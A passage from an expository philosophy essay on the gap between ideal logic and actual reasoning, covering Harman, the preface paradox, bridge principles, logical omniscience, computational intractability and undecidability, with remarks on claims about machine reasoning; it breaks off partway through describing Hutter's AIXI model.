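# Human reasoning, ideal logic and claims about machine minds

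## What "pure logic" means, and three claims about machines that rest on it

Logic is the study of what follows from what. Reasoning is the activity of forming beliefs, keeping or dropping them, and deciding what to do. People reason, and perhaps some animals and machines do too. The phrase "pure logic" conflates logic with reasoning. Someone who describes a fictional android as a creature of pure logic might mean that it makes only valid inferences, that its beliefs never conflict, that it always picks the best option, or just that it has no feelings. A thing could have any one of these properties without the others. Much of the disagreement about whether machines reason, and about what very capable machines would be like, depends on which of these properties a speaker has in mind.

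### Consequence, proof and inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives a small example. Someone looking for Ann knows that she is either in the museum or at the concert. A reliable friend reports that she is not in the museum, so she is at the concert.

The conclusion is a logical consequence of the two premises, meaning that it cannot be false if they are true. Logicians usually add that this must hold because of the form of the sentences, not their subject matter. "A or B; not A; therefore B" works whether the sentences are about Ann or election results. "This is red, so it is coloured" also cannot have a true premise and a false conclusion, but that is because of what red is, so most logicians would not count it as logical consequence in the strict sense.

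An argument is valid when its conclusion is a logical consequence of its premises, whether or not those premises are true. If the friend was mistaken and Ann is in the museum after all, the argument is still valid, but its conclusion is false.

A proof shows that an argument is valid. It is a finite list of sentences, each either a premise or derived from earlier sentences by a stated rule. The argument about Ann needs one step, while a theorem of number theory may need thousands. The theorem follows from the axioms even if nobody writes the proof down.

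Inference is different in kind because it happens to a thinker. The searcher hears the report, combines it with what they already know, and comes to believe that Ann is at the concert. This takes time and may not happen at all. The argument stays valid even if the searcher has forgotten about the concert, or decides that the friend is not so reliable and goes to the museum anyway.

There is more than one logic, so "what logic requires" is not quite one fixed thing. Classical logic, the usual default, allows the step from "it is not the case that not A" to "A", which intuitionistic logicians reject. J.C. Beall and Greg Restall hold that several logics can be equally correct. On their view, a conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every *case* where the premises are true, and there are several good ways to specify what a case is. Disputes about machines rarely depend on which logic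 is chosen.

### The ideal rational agent

Logic alone describes relations between propositions. To model a thinker, philosophers and economists add conditions on what the thinker believes and chooses. These conditions are easier to understand when added one at a time.

The weakest condition is consistency, which requires that all of the agent's beliefs could be true together. Someone who believes that Ann is at the museum or the concert, and also that she is at neither, is inconsistent. A thinker can easily meet this condition by believing almost nothing.

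An agent of this kind also believes every consequence of its beliefs. If it believes the axioms of arithmetic, it believes every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. This is called logical omniscience, and no finite thinker has it.

The next condition replaces all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability. If the searcher is certain that Ann is in exactly one of the two places and gives the museum 0.7, the concert must get 0.3. If a wholly trustworthy friend then rules out the museum, the concert's probability rises to 1, so the original argument is a special case. If A implies B, B must get at least as high a probability as A. The condition therefore still requires logical omniscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an agent who satisfies the postulates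 of subjective probability must know all the logical consequences of her commitments.

The last condition concerns choice. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$

Here $P$ is an option, the $x_i$ are its possible outcomes, $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$, and $u(x_i)$ measures how much the agent values that outcome. For example, a bet might have an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If the agent values only money, and values each euro equally, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A bet with the same stakes and a two-thirds chance of losing is worth 0, so the agent prefers the first bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses *as if* it were maximising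 such a sum.

Twentieth-century economists came to treat the theory as one about choices, and left open what reasoning, if any, produces them. The four conditions specify what a set of beliefs and choices should look like, not how a thinker arrives at them. They also don't restrict what an agent wants, so an agent that cares only about the number of teaspoons in the world can satisfy all four. They don't guarantee knowledge either, and an agent could be perfectly coherent and badly misinformed. The "economic man" of textbooks also has complete information and perfect foresight, but those are extra assumptions.

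The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes logic, probability theory and rational choice theory as models of narrow, well-defined domains. Everyday reasoning draws on analogy, metaphor and a great deal of background knowledge. AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tried to capture such reasoning in logic but fell well short.

### Does logic describe thought?

Some logicians once presented their subject as an account of how the mind works. The English mathematician George Boole opened *The Laws of Thought* (1854) by saying he would investigate "those operations of the mind by which reasoning is performed". He produced an algebra in which letters stand for classes of things, and $xy$ is the class of things that are in both $x$ and $y$. Most of the ordinary rules of algebra still apply, with one added rule, $xx = x$, because the things that are both red and red are just the red things.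 The only numbers that satisfy that equation are 0 and 1, so one can calculate with logical statements as though the letters were numbers that can only be 0 or 1.

Boole probably didn't learn any of this by studying minds. Burris (2022), in *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole’s Algebra of Logic*, concludes that Boole gave no significant insight into how the mind works and must have started from the algebra of numbers. Patton, in *Laws of Thought and Laws of Logic after Kant*, is more sympathetic, and reads Boole's laws as laws of thought that are not merely psychological and that get their authority from reproducing correct results in mathematics. Patton places Boole in a British tradition that had adopted Immanuel Kant's view of logic as a theory of how we ought to think, and left the study of how we do think to psychology. Boole's own remarks fit this fairly well. He held that a single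 example is enough to reveal a logical law and that further observations add no confidence, which would be a strange view of an empirical science. He also granted that people break the laws of correct reasoning all the time.

Others went further and made logic a part of psychology, a view known as psychologism. There are reasonable arguments for it. One is that logic deals with judgments, concepts and inferences, which are mental, and psychology studies the mental. Another is that logic is a set of instructions for thinking, and good instructions for any activity have to rest on knowledge of how the activity works. The German logician Benno Erdmann argued that we cannot conceive of an alternative logic, and that the limits of what we can conceive are facts about us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) sets out these arguments, which dominated German-speaking philosophy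 between 1890 and 1914, and traces much of their inspiration to John Stuart Mill. Mill at least sometimes treated even the principle of non-contradiction as a generalisation from experience, based on our noticing that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude one another.

Gottlob Frege, whose work founded modern logic, thought that this confused being true with being taken to be true. Psychological laws state when people accept a judgment, not whether it is true, and what follows from what would stay the same even if everyone's habits of thought changed. Frege thought logical laws primarily describe truth, so he did not simply treat psychology as a matter of "is" and logic as a matter of "ought". Logical laws yield an "ought" in the same way that a law of physics does, because people ought to think in accordance with what is so.

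Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, added three arguments in 1900. First, psychological laws are vague and only probable, while the laws of logic are exact and do not depend on observation. Second, psychological laws are about mental events, but the law that a proposition and its negation are never both true does not refer to minds. The third argument concerns the syllogism, an argument with two premises, such as "all men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal". If the laws of the syllogism were laws of how people think, nobody would commit a fallacy.

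The Dutch philosopher Gerardus Heymans answered the point about fallacies by arguing that people who reach a wrong conclusion have misunderstood the premises, and reason correctly from the premises as they took them. This is hard to refute, since one can always suppose a misunderstanding, but it therefore carries little weight without independent evidence that the misunderstanding took place. Moritz Schlick raised a more fundamental objection to Husserl. He argued that if logical laws are psychological laws, then some psychological laws are exact, and that Husserl had simply assumed otherwise. Many recent philosophers agree that Frege and Husserl begged the question. The First World War, more than any argument, ended the dispute.

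Still, the part of Frege's case that bears on machines is modest and seems to survive these objections. People can accept that a bad argument may convince a great many people without believing in eternal truths. Mill, too, explained validity without appealing to anyone's mental habits, by saying that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

### Standards, descriptions and advice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality distinguishes between normative theories, which set the standard for good reasoning, descriptive theories, which describe actual reasoning, and prescriptive theories, which give advice on how to reason. It uses arithmetic to illustrate them.

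A normative theory supplies the standard for judging answers. For whole numbers, that standard is Peano's axioms, which define the numbers by starting from zero and repeatedly taking the next one, and which include a principle of induction. A descriptive theory covers what people, animals or machines actually do with numbers. It might be a psychological account of mental arithmetic, or an algorithm that a computer uses to add very long numbers. A prescriptive theory sets out what a particular learner should do, given both the standard and the learner's abilities. Children and adults need different lessons, although the same axioms determine whether their sums are right.

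Describing someone's reasoning depends on the standard in one way, because an observer can't count errors without knowing which task the person was attempting. Someone who is given 2 and 2 and writes 22 has made a mistake if they were adding, but not if they were joining digits. Similarly, someone who is asked whether an argument is valid, and answers by considering whether its conclusion is likely, has failed at the logician's task but may have done well at a different one.

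The ideal rational agent, like Peano's axioms, is a standard. It does not accurately describe any human being, and nobody could act on the advice to "believe everything that follows from what you believe".

### Three claims about machines

Three common claims about AI take some part of this ideal and give it another job.

One of them is that language models do not reason, because they fail logic tests. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers often train it further to write out steps before it answers. The claim is reasonable in one respect. An argument that is valid for Ann and the museum is also valid for Bob and the bakery, so a system that grasped the form should give the same verdict on both. If its answers change with the wording, perhaps it is only matching patterns. The claim rests on an idealised reasoner who never departs from validity, and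 treats that ideal as the standard for whether a system reasons at all.

Another explanation of the failures, given in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's survey of the field, *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), is that language models appear irrational because testers score them by measures that differ from the goals of their training. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the models' verbal reasoning abilities do not seem to rest on any formal theory of reasoning and emerge as a by-product of training on vast amounts of text. Neither point settles whether the models reason, since a by-product of training could be either an imitation of reasoning or actual reasoning acquired in an unusual way.

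One claim about the future is that a sufficiently advanced AI will be a perfectly consistent maximiser, with no contradictions among its beliefs or preferences, and will always choose the option with the highest expected utility. People usually expect this because inconsistency leads to worse results, so a capable system, or the people who build it, will get rid of it. The claim relies on all four conditions of the ideal rational agent and turns a standard into a forecast. AI researchers call this ideal "perfect rationality". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use a definition from the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent maximises expected utility with every action, and note that this is not a realistic goal in most environments. A defender could answer that the forecast is only that systems will move towards the ideal as they improve, but that leaves open how close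 they will get and in which respects.

The remaining claim is an argument that no computer can think as people do, because human thought is not logic and computers do only logic. It treats the computer as an idealised device that starts from axioms and produces only their consequences. This picture has some basis, since digital circuits do carry out Boole's algebra of 0 and 1. But "computers do only logic" could mean that the circuits work this way, or that every conclusion a program reaches follows validly from what it started with, and the argument works only if the phrase keeps the same meaning throughout.

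"Human thought is not logic" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people often reason invalidly, or that they can do something no system of logic can. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 defended versions of the second claim using Kurt Gödel's incompleteness proof. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list, then there are statements in it that it can neither prove nor disprove.

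The same person may complain that a chatbot is hopeless at logic and that, being a computer, it has nothing but logic. Both complaints could be true of one machine, but only if "logic" refers to the machine's answers in the first complaint and its circuits in the second.

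## Why a valid argument does not tell you what to believe

The person looking for Ann could accept that she was at the concert or stop trusting the friend, and the argument was valid either way. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, used this kind of choice to challenge the traditional view that logic has authority over how people reason. Harman's argument is simple, and most of the dispute since has been about how much it shows.

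### Implication and inference

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, distinguishes reasoning from proof. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, by dropping some as well as adding others. Logicians obscure this distinction when they call modus ponens, the pattern "P; if P then Q; therefore Q", a "rule of inference" and phrase it as an instruction to infer Q. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, restates the pattern without the instruction, as the claim that a conditional and its "if" part jointly imply its "then" part. This implication is a relation between propositions and does not involve anyone's beliefs.

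A rule about what to believe would have to be added to logic. The obvious candidate, that anyone who believes P and "if P then Q" should believe Q, has many exceptions, although modus ponens has none. Suppose a traveller believes that if it is past midnight, the last train has gone. Her watch shows ten past twelve, so she believes it is past midnight. It follows that the train has gone, but when she reaches the platform, the train is still there. She should now give up one of her premises. Logic establishes only that the two premises and what she sees cannot all be true, not which premise is false. Whether she should blame the watch or the timetable depends on how reliable each has been.

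The philosopher John Broome added that every proposition implies itself, so if people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply, they ought to believe everything they already believe, including what they picked up from a baseless rumour.

Harman also objects that most consequences are useless. Anyone who believes that their socks are blue could also believe that their socks are blue or pigs can fly, along with endless other consequences. Storing them all would waste limited memory. This objection applies only to explicit beliefs, the ones a person stores. Implicit beliefs take up no room. Most people believe *implicitly* that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, for example, because it obviously follows from things they have stored. Harman proposes that people add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true (*Change in View*, 1986, as listed in Feldman's 1989 review).

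Other consequences would be interesting but are too hard to derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes Peano's axioms and wants to know about a theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people are only obliged to do what they can do, this person is not obliged to believe the theorem. Many much shorter proofs also take too much time and effort to find.

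Harman thinks even the weaker rule that people should avoid inconsistency has exceptions. Someone may notice a conflict in their beliefs without seeing how to fix it, and may have more urgent things to do. They should then sometimes live with the contradiction and keep it isolated. Harman thinks most people should treat many paradoxes this way. For example, a million grains of sand make a heap, one grain does not, and removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. These claims can't all be true, but people get on well without deciding which is false. Isolation matters because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who believed all the consequences of inconsistent beliefs would believe everything.

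### The preface paradox

In these cases inconsistency is excusable because people lack time or ability. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) introduced a puzzle in which inconsistency seems reasonable even for someone with plenty of both. An author finishes a carefully researched book and believes every claim in it. She also knows that careful authors make mistakes, so she believes the book contains at least one.

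Suppose the book makes 300 claims, she is 99% sure of each, and the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them are true is

$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$

or about 5%. She should expect around three errors and be about 95% sure that there is at least one. Her 300 claims and her belief that one of them is false cannot all be true, but she has good evidence for each of these 301 beliefs. Dropping a claim at random would barely help, since the other 299 would still have only about a 5% chance of all being true. To be more likely right than wrong about the whole book, she would have to cut it to 68 claims.

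If 95% is not enough for belief, a longer book would raise the figure. With 500 independent claims, she would be more than 99% sure that the book contained a mistake, and so surer of that than of any claim in it. If the claims instead all relied on one archive and were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all true could be as high as 99%. Most real books are presumably somewhere in between, and few authors would bet on having made no mistakes.

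The case counts against the rules that people should avoid inconsistency and that they should believe what follows from their beliefs. The statement "claim 1 and claim 2 and … and claim 300" follows from what the author believes, and she is right to reject it. Harman argues more generally that a rational person who knows they are fallible ought to believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, which makes the whole set of beliefs inconsistent.

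### Achilles and the Tortoise

Harman's objections concern which beliefs a person should end up with, but an older puzzle is about how anyone gets from premises to a conclusion at all. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss a step from Euclid. The premises are (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other.

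The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it in a notebook, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as D, and they carry on in the same way. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook holds about a thousand steps.

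Philosophers now treat Carroll's dialogue as a classic, but nobody published a response to it in his lifetime, as Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The argument from A and B to Z was already valid, and adding C did not improve it. Achilles keeps turning the inference into another premise, but however many premises he adds, somebody still has to draw the conclusion.

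Harman denies that the Tortoise's example shows that logic must consist of rules as well as truths, because the Tortoise could also accept the rule "from A and B, infer Z" and then not infer Z. Perhaps accepting a rule just means being disposed to follow it, in which case a thinker needs a disposition as well as premises. But a thinker also needs a disposition to get from "today is Friday" to "tomorrow is Saturday", and many logicians would not count that step as logic.

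### What inferring consists in

In 2012 the philosopher Paul Boghossian asked how inferring something differs from one belief merely causing another. Hearing about the concert might remind the searcher that they owe Ann money, but they have not inferred the debt from the concert. Boghossian proposed the Taking Condition, which Hlobil sets out in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. Under this condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

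This sounds right, but it can lead to Carroll's regress. If "taking" is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks just like proposition C, and the thinker still has to get from A, B and C to Z. Boghossian doubted that unconscious processes could stop the regress, at least when people can become aware of why they move from one belief to another. Wright (2012) agrees, if the Taking Condition holds, and concludes that philosophers should drop it. Boghossian later suggested that the taking is an intuition, a conscious impression that needs no justification of its own. Another proposal is that a thinker infers when rules built into their cognitive architecture guide the step from one thought to the next.

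These answers would give different results for machines. It would be hard to show that any program has a conscious impression of support, but a program could quite easily have rules built into its architecture.

Harman doubts that people are ever conscious of reasoning itself, rather than just its results. A written argument is one of those results. It goes step by step from premises to conclusion, but the reasoning behind it may adjust many beliefs at once, so the steps that a person or a language model writes down need not be the ones that produced the answer. Harman cites experiments with simulated trials, in which people first gave their opinions on general matters, such as the value of a certain sort of eyewitness identification, and then judged a difficult case. They disagreed about whether the defendant was guilty, but people on both sides were very confident, and the general opinions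 that served as their premises had changed by the time they reached a verdict. Harman's definition of reasoning allows premises to change in this way, though being so confident about a hard case doesn't count in favor of the reasoning.

### Bridge principles

Harman's objections defeat the simple rules, but a more careful rule might escape them. In an unpublished 2004 paper, the philosopher John MacFarlane used the term "bridge principle" for any general rule that links facts about implication to what people ought to believe, and set out to list the options. A principle can say what people *ought* to do, what they *may* do, or what they have some *reason* to do. It can concern believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it. The "ought" can also attach to different parts of the rule. "If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion" leaves only one way to comply, while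 "You ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion" also allows giving up a premise. The "ought" can attach in a third way too, so these choices produce eighteen principles, and more if one adds a condition that the person *knows* that the conclusion follows.

Four of them show how the objections bear on each choice. In the table, "disbelieving" means rejecting a claim, not just having no view on it.

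| Principle, for premises that imply a conclusion | Conclusion is absurd | Clutter | Excessive demands | Preface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever believes the premises ought to believe the conclusion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Whoever believes the premises, and knows that the conclusion follows, ought to believe it | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| People ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
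| Whoever knows that the conclusion follows has some reason not to believe the premises while disbelieving it | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Under the third principle, the traveller can stop trusting her watch, and someone with no opinion about socks and flying pigs has done nothing wrong. But a person could break this principle without being able to find out, by rejecting a theorem whose proof nobody could complete. The book's author breaks it too. Under the fourth principle, she has done nothing wrong, because her evidence that authors make mistakes can outweigh her reason to accept the long conjunction.

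MacFarlane thought this kind of leniency went too far. Someone who believes that Ann is in the museum or at the concert, believes that she is not in the museum, and denies that she is at the concert has made a plain mistake. Saying only that they went against one reason among several seems too weak. MacFarlane also worried about limiting the obligation to cases where people know what follows. We study logic partly to find out what we already ought to believe, and with that limit a person could escape obligations by knowing less logic. He chose to keep a strict "ought" and accept that the author has conflicting obligations, so that she falls short whatever she does.

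Feldman defends a different restriction, that people should believe the *obvious* consequences of what they believe. Harman had argued that this amounts to the original rule, since a chain of obvious steps can prove any consequence. Feldman replies that the argument is unsound. If P obviously implies Q, and Q obviously implies R, a person who believes P ought to believe Q, but the rule requires them to believe R only once they actually believe Q. Feldman is right about this, but a person who kept obeying the rule would still continue down the chain without end, and many of the obvious consequences would be clutter.

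### Guidance, standards and blame

Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that no principle satisfies everybody because philosophers have expected one principle to do three jobs. A *directive* guides a person deciding what to believe, an *evaluation* sets a standard for the beliefs themselves, and an *appraisal* is a basis for praising or blaming the person.

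Steinberger illustrates the difference with the utilitarian rule that one ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. Suppose someone lends a friend a bicycle and the friend dies in an accident on the way to work. A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual results will say the loan was wrong. But nobody would blame the lender, and the rule could not have guided them because they could not foresee the accident.

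Similarly, if a theorem's proof is too long for anyone to complete, that is no objection to logic as a standard for judging beliefs. A set of beliefs that conflicts with the theorem still contains a falsehood, whether or not anyone can find it. But the length of the proof is a serious objection to logic as advice, and as a basis for most kinds of blame. Steinberger argues that Harman was asking about advice, or "directives", while MacFarlane was mainly concerned with standards and blame, so their answers do not really compete.

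It is less clear whether logic can also supply directives, but Steinberger (2017) argues in *Consequence and normative guidance* that it can. The 2019 version works from what follows in a person's best estimation, and gives them reasons whose weight depends on the situation. The reason to accept the joint consequences of a handful of claims is practically decisive, but the reason to accept those of a whole book is not. The arithmetic supports this, since someone who is 99% sure of each of three independent claims should be about 97% sure of all three together. No sharp line separates three claims from 300, so the principle is vague, as Steinberger accepts.

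Hartry Field's bridge principle avoids the line by dropping all-or-nothing belief. If premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ imply $C$, then a person's degrees of belief, written $cr$, ought to satisfy

$cr(C) \geq cr(A_1) + \dots + cr(A_n) - (n - 1)$

A person's doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than their doubts about the premises added together. Someone who is 99% sure of each of two premises should be at least 98% sure of the conclusion. With ten such premises the minimum falls to 90%, and with a hundred it reaches zero. For the author's 300 claims it is 297 − 299 = −2, so she may be as doubtful as she likes about the book as a whole. The rule allows any figure where the earlier calculation gave 5%, because it doesn't assume that the claims are independent.

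This works well as a standard but is much less useful as advice, because people rarely know their degrees of belief to the nearest per cent. Harman adds that reasoning with probabilities can require memory and calculation that grow exponentially with the number of claims. With 300 claims there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of true and false, and without simplifying assumptions such as independence, a thinker might need a probability for each.

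Niko Kolodny questions whether consistency matters even as a standard. If someone believes both P and not-P, the evidence fails to support at least one of the two, and Kolodny thinks that is all that is wrong. They could become consistent by keeping the belief the evidence counts against, which would be no improvement. This seems persuasive for simple contradictions, but the preface case is harder. Kolodny holds that beliefs that fit the evidence will also be consistent, yet the author in that case appears to have evidence for all 301 of her beliefs, which are jointly inconsistent.

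### What survives

William Max Knorpp (1997), in *The Relevance of Logic to Reasoning and Belief Revision*, attacks Harman's starting definition, arguing that not all reasoning changes beliefs. He also argues that logic is highly relevant both to reasoning and to changing one's mind. He seems right about the definition. A mathematician who derives a contradiction from the supposition that there is a largest prime number is reasoning from something she does not believe. A defence lawyer can work out what the prosecution's story implies without accepting it. While they hold those premises fixed, logic comes much closer to settling which conclusions they may draw, though they still have to choose which of the endless consequences are worth drawing.

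Harman was less dismissive of logic than some summaries suggest. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman accepts that when something follows immediately from a person's beliefs, this can be a reason to believe it. Harman doubted whether logic is special here, since people also shouldn't keep beliefs that they know to be physically or geologically impossible together. The 1984 paper describes a failed attempt to find something special about logic, based on the idea that implications help people reason because they explain things. One difficulty was that a person can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, though the shadow does not explain the height. Harman thought there might be a way round that, but the theory failed anyway because some implications are immediately obvious without being logical ones. Harman admitted to still feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that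 logic must have some special role.

That question is still open. The broader suspicion that logic has no systematic link to what people ought to believe looks too strong, because beliefs that cannot all be true always include a false one, and consistency is a fair standard to hold people to. The distinction between implication and inference still holds, and Steinberger, for one, accepts it while answering the challenge. A valid argument rules out believing the premises while rejecting the conclusion, but the thinker has to decide which belief to change.

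Logic tests normally remove this choice by instructing people to take the premises as given. Outside a test, a person or program that accepts P and "if P then Q" but won't accept Q may have missed that Q follows, or may have seen it and begun to doubt P. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which.

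## Why no finite reasoner can follow logic completely

People often miss a consequence of their beliefs because they haven't had time to work it out. An ideal rational agent is logically omniscient, which means it knows everything that follows from what it believes. This idealization leads to bad advice even in simple cases, and part of the problem would remain no matter how much computing power a reasoner had.

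### A bet on a digit of pi

In the 1960s the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, described a case that is awkward for the theory. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage from Savage's draft because the version printed in 1967 garbled it.

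Suppose the prize for naming the digit is €10. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth €1. Computing the digit makes the prize certain, which adds €9. If the computer time costs €50, the person should guess.

The theory doesn't allow guessing, not even giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, which seems like the only honest answer. Suppose the digit is a 7. This is a truth of arithmetic, so within arithmetic it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016).

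The usual argument for obeying those rules is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Here the bookmaker only needs to compute the digit. If it is a 7, someone who sells the bookmaker a ticket for €1 that pays €10 on a 7 is bound to lose €9. But this seems to show that the seller knew less than the bookmaker, not that they were irrational.

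Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, and suspected but could not prove that doing so would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem concerns logical consequence in general, not just digits of π.

The statistician I.J. Good proposed imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't reveal it. The person can then coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows, though this replaces a question about arithmetic with one about somebody else's knowledge. Other statisticians keep the rules of probability as a standard and measure how far a person's probabilities fall short of it. Another proposal counts anything as possible until the agent finds that it conflicts with what they know. This is closer to how people think, but it makes what counts as possible depend on which conflicts the agent has had time to look for.

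### The cost of checking for contradictions

Checking beliefs for contradictions is, in general, no easier than checking what follows from them. A claim Q follows from a set of beliefs exactly when those beliefs and "not Q" cannot all be true, so a fast test for contradictions would also be a fast test for consequences.

The textbook test for consistency is a truth table, which has one line for each combination of true and false. Two propositions, "Ann is in the museum" and "Ann is at the concert", need four lines. Suppose someone believes that Ann is in one place or the other, and that she is not in the museum. These beliefs are consistent because both are true on the line where only the second proposition is true. Adding a third proposition, such as "Ann's phone is off", doubles the table to eight lines, and each additional proposition doubles it again.

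The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued for a less demanding standard of rationality, applied this test to 138 logically independent propositions, far fewer than anyone has opinions about. The table has

$2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$

lines. A machine that checked $10^{18}$ lines a second would need about $10^{16}$ years, which is some 800,000 times the age of the universe. Cherniak chose 138 because it would defeat even an imaginary computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and had been running since the Big Bang.

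However, this is how long the crudest method takes. Anyone who believes that Ann is not in the museum can cross out half the table without reading it. Programs called SAT solvers do this systematically. They try out a truth value, work out which other values must follow, and record the cause of any contradiction so that they don't repeat it. For 138 ordinary beliefs, this would normally take a fraction of a second.

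Solvers have also handled much larger problems. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used one to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A truth table for the second case would have $2^{7825}$ lines, a number with 2,356 digits, but the solver took about two days on a supercomputer. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, still class this as brute force, meaning a refined way of generating candidates and testing them. The label is fair, but the search would have been hopeless without the refinements.

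### Worst cases and typical cases

So Cherniak's figure doesn't show that checking 138 beliefs is hard. Some clever method might still be fast for *every* set of beliefs, but the evidence suggests that no such method exists.

Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, gives the example of a slower method that takes $2^n$ steps. At a thousand steps a second, it needs 12 days when $n$ is 30 and 35,000 years when $n$ is 50. At the same speed, a method that takes $n^3$ steps would need about two minutes when $n$ is 50.

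Anyone can quickly check whether all the beliefs are true on a given line of the truth table, but finding such a line seems to be much harder. Problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check in this way make up the class NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that testing consistency is NP-hard. Hardly anyone expects a fast method to exist, but the conjecture that there is none, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproved. It is often regarded as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. If it is true, every method for an NP-hard problem takes more than polynomial time on infinitely many inputs.

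NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which may be rare or odd. A method can be slow on infinitely many inputs and still be quick on nearly all the ones that come up in practice. Restricting the inputs can also remove the difficulty. If each belief links at most two propositions, as "Ann is in the museum or at the concert" does, a known method always tests consistency quickly. With three propositions per belief, the problem is NP-hard again.

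Supporters of probabilistic and neural-network theories of thought have criticised logic-based theories for being intractable, but van Rooij notes that their own theories have the same problem. She adds that even theories built on simple rules of thumb seem to run into it once they have to cover more than toy examples. She argues that such theories are often too general, because they describe a mind that could cope with any input, when real minds cope with a limited range. This seems right to me as a matter of method, but it gives up the ideal, since a reasoner that does well on a limited range has no guarantee of doing well outside it.

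### Questions that no method can settle

A truth table is finite, so a reasoner with enough time could finish it. Arithmetic is harder because its statements can be about all numbers. A reasoner can search through every possible proof in order of length, and will eventually find a proof if one exists. Otherwise the search never ends, and the reasoner can't tell from the search whether there is no proof or just a very long one.

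Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. Turing's argument starts with a program that could predict whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Another program could then look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite, making the prediction wrong, so no such predictor can exist. But "this program finishes" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, which has a proof if it is true. A method for deciding which statements are provable would therefore also predict which programs finish, so it can't exist either. Problems like this are called *undecidable*, and extra time or memory does not help solve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related result, that the policy of disbelieving whatever is logically inconsistent with one's evidence can be unworkable even for agents with unlimited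 computational resources.

Dean and Naibo argued from results of this kind that open questions in mathematics would stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason they are difficult for people. Programs had already settled some open questions. In the 1990s, an automated theorem prover solved the Robbins problem, which concerns the algebra that grew out of Boole's work. Dean and Naibo answered that such programs succeed by brute-force search, and only on statements with a simple logical form. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every statement, so it is a poor guide to which particular statements a machine can prove.

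### AIXI, an agent without these limits

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs that take in its actions and put out observations and rewards. It considers all of them. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight

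$2^{-\ell}$

so a program that is ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This builds in a preference for simple explanations. As observations arrive, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced something else. It then works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the remaining programs by weight, and takes the best.

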